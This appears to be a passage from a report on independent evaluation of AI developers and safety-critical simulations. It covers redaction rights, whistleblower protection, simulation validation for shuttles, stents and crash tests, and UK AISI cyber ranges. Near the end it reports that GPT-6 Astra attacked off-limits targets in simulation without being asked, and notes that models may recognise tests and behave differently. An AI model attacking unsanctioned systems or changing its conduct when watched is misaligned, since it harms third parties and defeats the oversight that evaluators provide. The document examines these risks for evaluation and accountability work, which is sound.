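In March 2026 Anthropic still had the right to veto METR's review. METR disclosed this in the review's appendix and said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions. Under the terms Anthropic announced in October, METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto, though Anthropic may still require narrow redactions, according to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic's other evaluators have more limited rights to publish.

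According to METR, Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" from the November assessment of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic's stated aim was narrow, to keep other developers from going faster, but the redactions removed most of METR's best evidence. METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The report came out a week after the assessment ended, so delay was not a problem.

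OpenAI's assessors also publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. According to Apollo Research's account of its own agreement, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove even the evidence behind a conclusion, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them. This is slightly broader than METR's right to say whether a finding depends on redactions.

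Under its terms, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This keeps rumours out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI a say over evidence that may exist only in employees' memories, such as a manager's remark that nobody reads the monitoring alerts. If OpenAI refuses to attest to something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

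Goodfire, another of the four assessors, will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it doesn't count as an outside check on OpenAI's claims.

Charnock and colleagues recommend stricter terms than either company has accepted. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter and keep editorial control. The developer would see each report before publication and have a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would say whether each redaction was material.

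### An evaluator who has read the missing passages

Only someone who has read the full text of a report can tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassment. Anthropic has asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions in its risk reports. METR uses four criteria: how much Anthropic removed, whether the stated reason is true, whether the redaction fairly balances the company's interests and the public's, and whether the missing text matters to any of METR's disagreements with the report.

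The earliest example is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had removed details of how it trains models, how it filters their training data and how one generation differs from the next. METR found the redactions small, clearly marked and reasonable, but some hid evidence METR had relied on when it agreed that the models' abilities were limited. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a description of the kind of evidence it had removed, without the numbers.

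In March 2026 METR examined five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property, but METR noted that one of these contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. METR thought Anthropic could release part of another redacted passage with little downside. It judged that the redacted text would have added little to the public's understanding of the risk and had little influence on METR's own conclusions.

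These judgements are useful, but they cover only text that Anthropic wrote and then removed. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have included other things it had told METR privately. A developer could therefore keep an awkward fact out of such a review by omitting it from the first draft. The gap became more obvious in the spring, when METR reviewed what Anthropic had written about the risks of automated research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions, and METR did not assess whether the company was right to withhold evidence.

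An evaluator with these arrangements can still be blunt. In May, METR (2026) published its view that this part of Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a staff survey Anthropic cited provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

### When the secret is the evidence

The November assessment was a harder case because METR was asked to measure the trade secret itself. Figures on how fast Anthropic is improving its models could also help a rival catch up. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

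A British House of Commons committee has tried to get the unredacted report. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November. On 4 December Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to supply it or the missing information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

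Byrne argues that a good reason to keep something from competitors is not a good reason to keep it from a parliamentary committee. That seems right in principle, but Anthropic could fairly answer that politicians are not trained to protect such material and that other parliaments would soon ask for the same. It would be safer to show the material to a government body with secure premises and technical staff, which could tell the committee whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusions.

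A second confidential reader would not satisfy everyone. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. Companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and there are no settled methods for testing them. A laboratory can usefully report a shuttle's stopping distance as a bare number because the method for measuring it is settled. While experts still disagree about the method, other researchers need to see the evidence to find mistakes.

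### From a finding to a decision

Publishing a finding doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. In its March review, METR recommended that Anthropic expand monitoring of its programming tool, Claude Code, from 10% of activity to nearly all. Anthropic was free to refuse or ignore the advice.

American transport law offers a partial solution. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't order anyone to adopt its recommendations. When it makes one to the Secretary of Transportation, however, the Secretary must by law reply in writing within 90 days, saying whether the department will adopt it and giving reasons for any refusal. Charnock and colleagues propose something similar for AI, where the developer would publish which recommendations it will adopt and how, and report its progress.

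They also describe how serious findings would be escalated. A senior employee responsible for safety would be formally accountable for the response. If that person didn't resolve the problem, the evaluator would go to the board or another oversight body, and in the worst cases to the government. For the shuttle, the laboratory would tell the head of safety on Monday that the brakes fail at dusk. If evening services were still running, it would tell the board on Wednesday and the city on Friday. The agreement has to set out these steps in advance, because a laboratory bound by an ordinary confidentiality clause could be sued for telling the city.

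The people who must act on an evaluation also need the power to stop a release. At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay one. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the company's directors but does not approve individual models. Both companies can therefore stop their own releases, and Anthropic apparently has. In UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), the Conservative MP David Reed referred to Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model.

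Reed asked whether ministers had talked to the US government about the pause and about proposals to let that government temporarily halt AI development on safety grounds. The reply, on 3 December, addressed neither. It said that the AI Security Institute continues to test the world's most capable models before deployment. The institute has no power to require this testing. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute.

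A company can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, but a developer can usually release an AI model unless a regulator intervenes. The new laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to get permission before releasing a model. The European Commission has more power. Under the EU's AI Act, it can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, though it would normally do so after the model is on the market.

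### Legal protection for people who report problems

Researchers who have no agreement with a developer are free to publish what they like, but the developer may punish them for the testing. Shayne Longpre and colleagues write in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that companies' terms of use often forbid the probing that safety research requires, so a researcher who finds a fault risks a suspended account or a lawsuit. They ask developers to promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow the rules for disclosing vulnerabilities, and not to suspend their accounts without an independent review.

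Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. The policy doesn't bind private companies, and it covers only security research, which may not include studies of whether a chatbot encourages dangerous behaviour.

Employees know more than outside researchers and have more to lose. In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI then released former staff from the agreements.

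California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, and only when they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. It doesn't cover reports to an outside evaluator. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Embedded evaluators aren't the developer's employees, so they lack this protection even if they have an employee's access. Their protection from lawsuits depends largely on their contract.

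An evaluator can ask whether anyone has used these channels. In 2025 METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle on the sabotage report or on the documents it relied on. METR could not publish the answers to its questionnaire, so readers do not know what Anthropic said.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (2026) gives both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It called the matter a "breach of trust" and said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

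The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had described the problem as the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher whose work includes talking to an evaluator can still share something a policy forbids, and a company can enforce a real policy more eagerly against people who have become inconvenient. To judge the accounts, an outsider would need to know what the researchers told METR, which rule this broke, and how OpenAI has treated similar breaches unrelated to safety.

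Even if OpenAI's dismissals were entirely justified, they could make evaluations worse. An engineer who isn't sure which conversations with an evaluator are allowed will probably say less, and the evaluator won't know what it missed. Apollo's staff will depend on such conversations during their four months at OpenAI. The company could reduce the problem by giving employees and evaluators the same written list of what staff may discuss, and by naming someone outside the employee's chain of command to settle doubtful cases before anyone speaks. It could then still dismiss anyone who leaked secrets, and other employees would know they could safely answer an evaluator's questions.

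## When a simulation counts as evidence of safety

Much of the evidence in a developer's files comes from simulations rather than measurements of the product. The simulation may be a set of equations for how a metal implant bends, a virtual street for a driverless shuttle, or an imitation company network for an AI model to attack. The evaluator has to judge how far the results apply to the product in real use.

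### Why developers simulate

Some events are too dangerous to stage and too rare to wait for, such as a child running out in front of the shuttle at dusk in the rain. Makers of medical devices have a similar problem with testing on patients. According to an abstract published by NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, they can use a computer model to explore how a device behaves in the body without exposing anyone to harm.

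Simulation also makes it practical to test many variations. Five speeds, four kinds of weather, five levels of light, six kinds of pedestrian and ten starting positions give 6,000 versions of one crossing. At 20 minutes each, running every version once on a track would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of working days, and the next software update could make the results out of date. A cluster of computers might finish overnight. Car occupants also vary, and *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* argues that protecting them better now depends on accounting for their differences.

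According to *Facilitating Virtual Testing at an Industrial Level by Simulation Data Management* (2026), car makers can save significant sums by replacing some physical crash tests with virtual ones. These savings are a sensible reason to simulate, but they also give a developer a reason to overrate its simulation.

### What makes a prediction credible

The developer should first write down what it wants to know. *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices*, by the FDA scientist Pathmanathan (2024), recommends asking about the real world rather than the model, and avoiding questions as broad as "Is the device safe?" For the shuttle, a usable question is whether, travelling at 20 km/h on dry tarmac in daylight, it stops before touching an adult who crosses at walking pace. The developer also has to specify what the simulation is for, because using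 it to choose which crossings to test on the track is much less demanding than using it to replace the track tests.

The next step, code verification, checks that the software solves its equations correctly, usually on a problem with a known answer. By a formula from school physics, a vehicle braking from 20 km/h at a steady 4 metres per second squared should stop in 3.86 metres. If the software gives 4.10, something is wrong with the code or its settings. The time step is a common cause. A simulation that updates ten times a second moves the shuttle 56 centimetres between updates, so it may register the pedestrian half a metre late. The developer can halve the step repeatedly until the answer stops changing.

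Correct code can still solve the wrong equations, such as ones that ignore tyre wear. Validation tests for this by comparing the model's predictions with real measurements. It is easy to confuse with calibration, in which the developer adjusts the model until it reproduces a known result. Euro NCAP's *Human Body Model Simulations in Frontal Impacts* counts a comparison as validation only if nobody has changed the model's parameters since calibration. If the developer adjusts the tyre friction until ten simulated stops match ten real ones, the match shows only that the model can be made to fit those stops. To test its predictions, the developer needs to compare it with another real stop without adjusting the friction again.

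The developer then has to quantify the remaining uncertainty and show that it validated the simulation for the conditions in the claim. Engineers at NASA and its contractors faced that last problem in January 2003, after insulating foam struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. While the crew was in orbit, the engineers estimated the damage with a model called Crater. Their own slides listed the foam's volume as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches in the tests the model was based on.

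The Crater model predicted that the foam that struck Columbia had caused damage deeper than the heat-resistant tiles were thick. Engineers discounted this prediction, partly because the model tended to overestimate damage from small debris. Columbia broke up on re-entry, killing all seven astronauts. The foam had made a hole in the leading edge of the wing, which is made of reinforced carbon panels, not tiles. Crater may have been a reasonable tool for small debris hitting tiles, but nobody had grounds to trust or correct its predictions for debris 640 times as large.

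### A margin of 0.8 metres

Suppose the shuttle's developer makes a series of stops on a track and simulates the same stops. The simulation underestimates the stopping distance by 0.4 metres on average, and the error varies from stop to stop with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. In the simulated crossing, the shuttle stops 0.8 metres short of the pedestrian.

Subtracting the average error leaves 0.4 metres, which looks safe. But on some stops the error is larger than average. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 95% of them are smaller than

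0.4 + 1.645 × 0.3 = 0.89 metres

The allowance of about 0.9 metres exceeds the simulated margin of 0.8 metres, so the simulation does not support the claim on its own. The error has about a 9% chance of exceeding 0.8 metres, so the shuttle would touch roughly one pedestrian in 11. A developer that claims success 99% of the time would need a margin of at least 1.1 metres, because the multiplier for 99% is 2.326.

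This calculation assumes that the developer knows the average and the standard deviation exactly, but it has only estimated them from a few stops. If it made n stops, the allowance for the next one is

average + t × standard deviation × √(1 + 1/n)

where t comes from Student's t-distribution and grows as n shrinks. With ten stops, t is 1.83 and the allowance is 0.98 metres. An evaluator may want more than that, because ten unusually good stops would make the allowance too small. The last column of the table gives the allowance needed to be 95% confident of covering at least 95% of all future stops.

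| Track stops | Allowance for the next stop | Allowance covering 95% of stops, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.10 m | 1.66 m |
| 10 | 0.98 m | 1.27 m |
| 30 | 0.92 m | 1.07 m |
| Unlimited | 0.89 m | 0.89 m |

More track tests therefore help, but only down to 0.89 metres. Beyond that, the developer has to improve the simulation or make the shuttle stop sooner. It could also add 0.4 metres to every simulated stop, but this would be a calibration and would need checking against new track tests.

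The assumption of normal errors may be the weakest part. If the brake controller restarts in one stop out of 50 and adds three metres, 30 track stops have a 55% chance of missing it, in which case the calculated allowance would be far too small. The allowance also applies only at the speed the developer tested. From tests at a single speed, the developer can't determine whether the average error of 0.4 metres arises because the real shuttle reacts late or because its brakes are weaker. At twice the speed, a late reaction would double the error to 0.8 metres, while weaker brakes would quadruple it to 1.6, since braking distance grows with the square of speed.

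### How much rigour is enough

No simulation passes every possible check, so someone has to decide how much checking is enough. The most influential method for deciding this is V&V 40, a standard for medical devices that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published in 2018. The FDA recognises the standard and builds on it in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), its guidance for companies that submit simulations as evidence.

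Under V&V 40, the rigour required of a simulation depends on its "model risk". This combines the model's influence, meaning how much the decision rests on the simulation compared with other evidence, and the harm that a wrong decision could do. A simulation that replaces human trials of a heart valve therefore needs far more checking than one that supplies a single figure among many for a tongue depressor.

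The standard divides the checking into 13 factors, such as numerical errors, the quality of the inputs and how closely the validation tests resemble the intended use. The developer sets a goal for each. For instance, it might test a single sample if the risk is low, or enough samples for a statistical analysis if it is high. The FDA also wants companies to assess the adequacy of their evidence twice, once before collecting it and again afterwards.

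Pathmanathan's example of a good question is whether a device resists fatigue fracture under the worst radial loading that its maker expects. For a stent, a small mesh tube that holds an artery open, radial loading is the squeeze that the artery applies with each heartbeat. At 72 beats a minute, the artery squeezes the stent about 380 million times in ten years, and a bench machine running at 60 cycles a second takes 73 days to apply that many squeezes.

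Suppose the stent comes in 12 sizes. The maker could simulate all of them, find the one whose metal stretches most, and bench-test only that one. The bench test would then provide most of the evidence, so the simulation's influence would be moderate. If the maker skipped the bench test and relied on the simulation, its influence would be high. The harm is severe in both cases, because a broken stent can block or pierce the artery.

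Suppose samples of the alloy survive 380 million cycles if they stretch by no more than 0.45%. The simulation divides the stent into small blocks and predicts a stretch of 0.360% in the stent size that stretches most. Halving the width of the blocks raises the result to 0.390%, and halving it again raises it to 0.3975%. The second increase is a quarter of the first, so the results are converging on 0.400%. The coarsest version underestimated the stretch by a tenth because its blocks were too large, even though its physics was correct.

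The maker then squeezes real stents and finds that they stretch 6% more than the simulation predicts, with a standard deviation of 4%. Using the same formula as for the shuttle, the 95% allowance is about 12.6%, which raises 0.400% to 0.4503%. This is just over the limit even before allowing for a small sample, so the simulation can't replace the bench test. It may still be good enough for choosing which size to test, because an error that affects all 12 sizes equally doesn't change their order. If the second-worst size comes out at 0.395%, the maker should test the two worst sizes.

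Even a perfect answer would cover only squeezing, but stents in the thigh also bend, twist and shorten as the patient walks. Dierk Scheinert and colleagues (2005) X-rayed 121 legs with stents in the thigh or knee arteries and found fractured stents in 37% of the legs. A company that simulated only the heartbeat for such a stent could do every calculation correctly and still miss most of what breaks the stent. Slides on V&V 40 hosted by NIBIB, the US biomedical engineering institute, suggest that a developer who can't carry out its credibility plan may need to redefine how it will use the simulation. For instance, the developer could narrow its claim to exclude thigh arteries.

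V&V 40 gives the developer a lot of discretion. ASME's *An Emerging Regulatory Framework for Medical Device Simulation* describes the standard as a framework for deciding on the level of rigour, not a step-by-step manual, and the standard sets no universal pass mark. The developer proposes the ratings of influence and harm, and has an incentive to rate both low. In the United States, an FDA reviewer can disagree with those ratings. But FDA scientists have also helped a company apply the standard in a real submission, and *Credibility assessment process in regulatory submissions* (Hariharan and Morrison, 2019) presents that case as a possible model. Such help probably leads to better simulations, but it would create a self-review threat if the same scientists then decided whether the simulation was credible.

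The FDA's guidance is for models based on physics or biological mechanisms. MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions* notes that the guidance doesn't cover standalone machine-learning models.

### Virtual crash tests

Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, has to check simulations from models that car makers build, run and keep. Its *Crash Protection Virtual Testing Protocol* (2025), in use since January 2026, is designed to establish confidence in a maker's model without access to it.

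The carmaker simulates a prescribed set of crashes and uploads the results at least two weeks before the physical tests. Euro NCAP checks the quality of the data, for example that the energy in unphysical distortions of the simulated parts stays below 10% of the total internal energy. Euro NCAP then issues a reference number, which must be visible on the test equipment in every video, so that nobody can swap in a prediction made afterwards.

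Two of the crashes are then tested physically on a sled, which reproduces the jolt of a collision on a car body fitted with seats, belts, airbags and dummies, without wrecking a whole car. If the measurements agree well enough with the predictions, the simulations of the other crashes count towards the car's rating. The maker may not change the model at any point. If the comparison fails, the maker has to show that the conditions of the sled test were responsible. Euro NCAP may then allow a rerun of the two crashes, in which the maker can correct only the dummy's position, the seat's initial deformation, the belt's position and the force of the jolt.

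The pass marks are fairly generous. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the curve from each important sensor has to score above 0.5. Injury measurements are expressed as percentages of the limit, and the simulated and physical results have to agree to within 30 percentage points. Only measurements that reach half the limit in the physical test count. Suppose the limit for chest compression is 60 millimetres, and the dummy's chest compresses by 42 millimetres in the physical test (70% of the limit) but 27 in the simulation (45%). The difference of 25 points passes, although the simulated figure is 36% too low. A simulation with that much error can't reliably distinguish chest compression at 75% of the limit from compression at 100%. This tolerance may be acceptable for a consumer rating that also relies on full-scale crashes, but it would be too loose if approval to sell a car depended on the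 simulation alone.

*Euro NCAP Virtual Testing in Frontal Impacts*, by Klug, Ressi and colleagues, reports how the method performed in pilots with two cars in Europe, using dummies of three sizes at 35, 50 and 56 km/h. Predictions of acceleration were reasonably good, with scores above 0.6 almost everywhere. Predictions for the lower legs were poor. The simulation greatly overestimated a shin load in one car and greatly underestimated one in the other. Three pilots in China had the same problem, so Euro NCAP has left the lower legs out of the virtual assessment for now. Validation should work this way, with the evaluator accepting a model for some questions and rejecting it for others.

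The Chinese results are weaker evidence of predictive ability because those simulations used the jolt measured in the physical tests. The European pilots also had a conflict of interest. Associations of car makers and parts suppliers funded them jointly with Euro NCAP, and two of the paper's authors work for car makers. Klug and colleagues say openly that the thresholds had to be "achievable by industry with reasonable effort". This is fair, since physical tests of the same crash also vary. But it means the thresholds partly reflect what current models can do, not just how accurate a safety rating needs to be.

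### Simulated driving

A crash dummy makes no decisions, so in one respect the effect of a collision on it is easier to predict than how an automated vehicle will behave in traffic. UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that drive themselves in motorway lanes, allows simulation especially for situations that are hard to create on a track or a road. The manufacturer has to show what the simulation tool covers, that it is valid for the situation in question, and how well its results match physical tests.

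The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles is more detailed. The manufacturer must document how it manages its simulation tools, what experience its staff have, where the input data came from, and how it verified the code, validated the results and estimated the uncertainty. UN guidelines on assessing automated driving take a similar approach, with more scrutiny when the simulation has more influence on the assessment or an error could hurt someone more seriously, much like V&V 40.

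Under these European rules, the manufacturer prepares the credibility assessment, and an approval authority or its technical service audits it. Either auditor can run physical tests to check the simulation. Technical services are often commercial testing companies that the manufacturer pays, so the evaluator can still depend on the developer when a government sets the rules. The EU regulation has no equivalent of Euro NCAP's 30-point limit. Instead, the manufacturer justifies its own measures of accuracy, and the auditor needs enough expertise to challenge them.

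For the driverless shuttle, the hardest part to simulate is probably what its sensors detect. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025), a protocol whose scenarios include crossing pedestrians, defines "perfect perception" as a condition in which every object within the sensors' idealised field of view has a 100% probability of existing. Under that assumption, a simulation can test whether the shuttle brakes in time once it has recognised someone, but not whether the camera mistakes a person in a grey coat for a wall. An evaluator who sees 10,000 simulated crossings in which every pedestrian was detected should therefore ask whether the simulated cameras could have missed anyone.

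### When the developer owns the simulator

A developer can usually rerun a simulation as often as it likes, with different settings, and delete bad results without anyone else seeing them. Hitting a dummy on a test track is harder to hide because it leaves damage and witnesses. The developer might simulate 1,000 crossings, find 30 collisions, decide that the friction setting was unrealistic, and run them again. That decision could be honest, but if the developer reviews the settings only after bad results, the errors that remain will tend to favour the shuttle.

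Choosing the scenarios offers the same opportunity, as when Boeing left the faulty sensor out of its simulator tests of MCAS.

One remedy is to select the scenarios by an outside criterion. John Scanlon and colleagues (2021), at the driverless taxi company Waymo, tested the company's software in simulated reconstructions of 72 fatal crashes that occurred in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. The software avoided the crash in all 52 simulations where it replaced the vehicle that had initiated the conflict, and in 82% of the 39 where it replaced the vehicle that had to respond. Because Waymo couldn't pick only easy crashes, these results are more informative than results from scenarios it invented. However, Waymo owned both the software and the simulation, and past crashes between human drivers don't include any new kinds that automated vehicles might cause.

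Track tests are a stronger check on a simulation when the developer doesn't know in advance which scenarios the evaluator will repeat. Suppose a simulation covers 20 crossings and is badly wrong about three of them. If the developer knows which two the evaluator will repeat on the track, it can make sure the simulation matches the track results for those two. If the evaluator instead draws two at random after receiving the simulation results, it has a 28% chance of picking at least one bad prediction, or 60% if it draws five. The developer also has a reason to improve all 20 predictions, since it can't tell which ones the evaluator will draw.

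Carmakers currently know which frontal crashes Euro NCAP will check physically. According to Klug and colleagues, Euro NCAP is introducing random selection for side crashes in 2026 and expects to do the same for frontal crashes by 2029. In CarExpert's *Euro NCAP to stop automakers gaming crash tests with real world testing*, Euro NCAP's head, Michiel van Ratingen, says that carmakers will declare a range of conditions for driver-assistance systems and that "we will basically test whatever we think is interesting to test" within that range.

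Recording predictions before the test, as Euro NCAP requires, prevents a developer from adjusting the model to fit the results. This is much like registering a drug trial, and it costs almost nothing. A city could ask the shuttle's developer to submit its predicted stopping distances on Monday and run the track tests on Friday. The developer could still leave out the crossings it expected to get wrong, so the city should choose which ones to test.

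Independent reruns are the most expensive remedy. If the evaluator runs the developer's model with the developer's settings, it will find only mistakes in the reporting. Changing the settings is more useful. The evaluator could simulate worn tyres and a camera delay of a tenth of a second, then check whether the result is still safe. It can do this on the developer's computers if the model is a trade secret. A second simulator from another team gives the best check, although both teams may make the same error if they rely on the same textbook or road data.

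The physical test also needs protection from interference. Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Side Impact* requires laboratory staff to warn a manufacturer's representative the first time they suspect that person of interfering with the set-up, and to send the person away the second time.

### A simulated company network

AI evaluators build simulations for the same reasons engineers do. The UK AI Security Institute built Zero Energy, a simulated company with strong defences, to find out whether a model could break into a real one like it. The institute makes the simulation and the developer supplies the model, so the developer can't choose the scenario or tune the test.

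The network belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that UK AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier networks of this kind contained a weak route for models to find. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) instead examines whether models can find and exploit a way through a network with no intentionally planted route. The models had to recover the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the research part of the network, with no human help.

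OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. UK AISI reported that in April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier network from the institute, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

The institute and the people who covered the test have been clear about how it differed from real conditions. The differences below come from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The second column is a judgement of each difference's likely effect.

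| Departure from real conditions | Likely effect on the attack |
|---|---|
| No security staff or AI defenders responded to the intrusion | Easier |
| A router error let the models reach protected internal services from the start | Easier |
| A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off | Easier |
| The software patches dated from before September 2026 | Easier |
| There were no cloud systems, real users or leftover old equipment | Unclear, since there were fewer ways in but less to navigate |
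| The models had no internet access | Harder |
| The models' safeguards were off | Easier than for an ordinary customer, but not for someone who had stolen the model |

The institute's attack succeeded in all 12 runs, which is strong evidence about this network. If the true success rate were below 78%, a perfect score would occur less than 5% of the time. But all 12 runs attacked the same network. Like repeating the same crossing with the shuttle, this gives little information about how much the success rate varies between companies.

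Whether the simulation is good enough depends on the claim being tested, as under V&V 40. OpenAI had already rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. One criterion for that rating is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Success in simulation is strong evidence for that claim, because nobody had left the models a route in and they had to do original research to get there. The router error weakens the result but doesn't invalidate it. Thesis9 describes the models as having effectively started with a foothold inside the network, so the test supports the claim that they can take over a hardened network from there, but doesn't show that they can break in from outside. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

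The simulation gives very little support to the claim that an ordinary customer could use the public model to break into a real company. The institute switched off the safeguards that would hinder such a customer, and it included no defenders who might have noticed a 15-hour attack. To measure how much defenders matter, the institute would need to run the simulation with and without them. It could also validate the simulated network by comparing the results with those of authorised attacks on isolated copies of several real companies' networks.

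A failure is harder to interpret than a success. The institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model might get further with more money, better tools or human guidance. It also says GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. That model had been involved in the July attack on Hugging Face's real servers, so its failure on Zero Energy does not show that it is safe.

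The harm from being wrong also differs between decisions. After the test, the NCSC urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. If the simulation exaggerates the danger, they will have spent some money on defences they probably needed anyway. Releasing the model without safeguards because it failed to carry out a simulated attack would require far better evidence.

In another kind of simulation, language models stand in for the whole environment and write the replies that real computers would send. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) used this method to test whether GPT-6 Astra would attack off-limits targets when asked only to complete a hacking test. GPT-6 Astra did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. No real system was at risk, but a language model may invent a reply that no server would give, and a capable model may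 notice this and recognise the test.

The institute could check for such errors by sending the same commands to the imitation and to a real but isolated computer. Until it does, the difference between the models is more trustworthy than any model's exact attack rate, because all three faced the same imperfect imitation. Even the difference could mislead if the newest model is better at spotting the imitation and behaves differently when it does.

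## Putting tests, simulations, audits and field data together

A developer can support a safety claim with tests of the real product, simulations, audits and field data (records of how the product behaves in ordinary use). Each kind of evidence has gaps that another kind can often fill.

| Evidence | What it can show about the driverless shuttle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Track tests | How often the shuttle brakes in crossings that somebody staged | Crossings that nobody thought of staging |
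| Simulation | How the shuttle copes with thousands of variations | Anything missing from the model, such as dirt on the camera |
| Audit | Whether the developer logged every run and tested the software now on the street | Whether the shuttle brakes |
| Field data | How often the shuttle hits people in real traffic | Dangers too rare to have happened yet |

An audit is probably the best of the four methods for finding out that the developer staged 320 crossings and discarded the worst 21, even though it doesn't measure the shuttle at all.

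### Three divided by n

Suppose the shuttle brakes in all of n staged crossings. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p) to the power of n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the p that makes this chance exactly 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, for small p the bound is close to

p ≈ 3/n

If a shuttle makes 100 crossings without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. This estimate comes from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of crossings to give an approximate upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. By the same rule, a claim that the shuttle crosses safely at least 99% of the time needs 300 crossings without a failure, close to the exact figure of 299. If the shuttle fails once, the rule uses 4.7 instead of 3, and if it fails twice, 6.3.

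The rule applies only if the trials are independent and representative. Sending the same dummy across at the same speed 299 times is closer to one trial than to 299. An average can also hide poor performance in some conditions. If 30 of the 299 crossings took place at dusk, the bound for dusk alone is about 10%, and a developer that wants to claim 99% at dusk needs another 299 dusk crossings.

### Why road miles can't rule out rare deaths

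*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the same formula to road deaths. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier, a developer would have to run them for 275 million miles without a death. That would take 12.5 years with 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

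Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of covering the minimum 275 million miles without a death. If deaths occur, the developer has to estimate their rate instead. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating it to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars.

More cars would shorten the wait, and 10,000 of them could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks (Kalra, 2016, *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*). But a developer would be putting 10,000 unproven cars on the road to find out whether they are safe. If they were three times as deadly as human drivers, about nine people would die in those six weeks.

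Peter Bishop, an engineer at the safety consultancy Adelard, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (2016), he argued that seat belts and airbags will still keep most crashes from becoming fatal when nobody is driving. Crashes are common enough that about a million miles would be informative, which 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each. Counting crashes is a good way to catch an unsafe car early, but it doesn't show whether deaths would fall, because driverless cars may crash in different ways. If they had half as many crashes as people do, but each was three times as likely to kill, deaths would rise by 50%.

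### When a second check adds little

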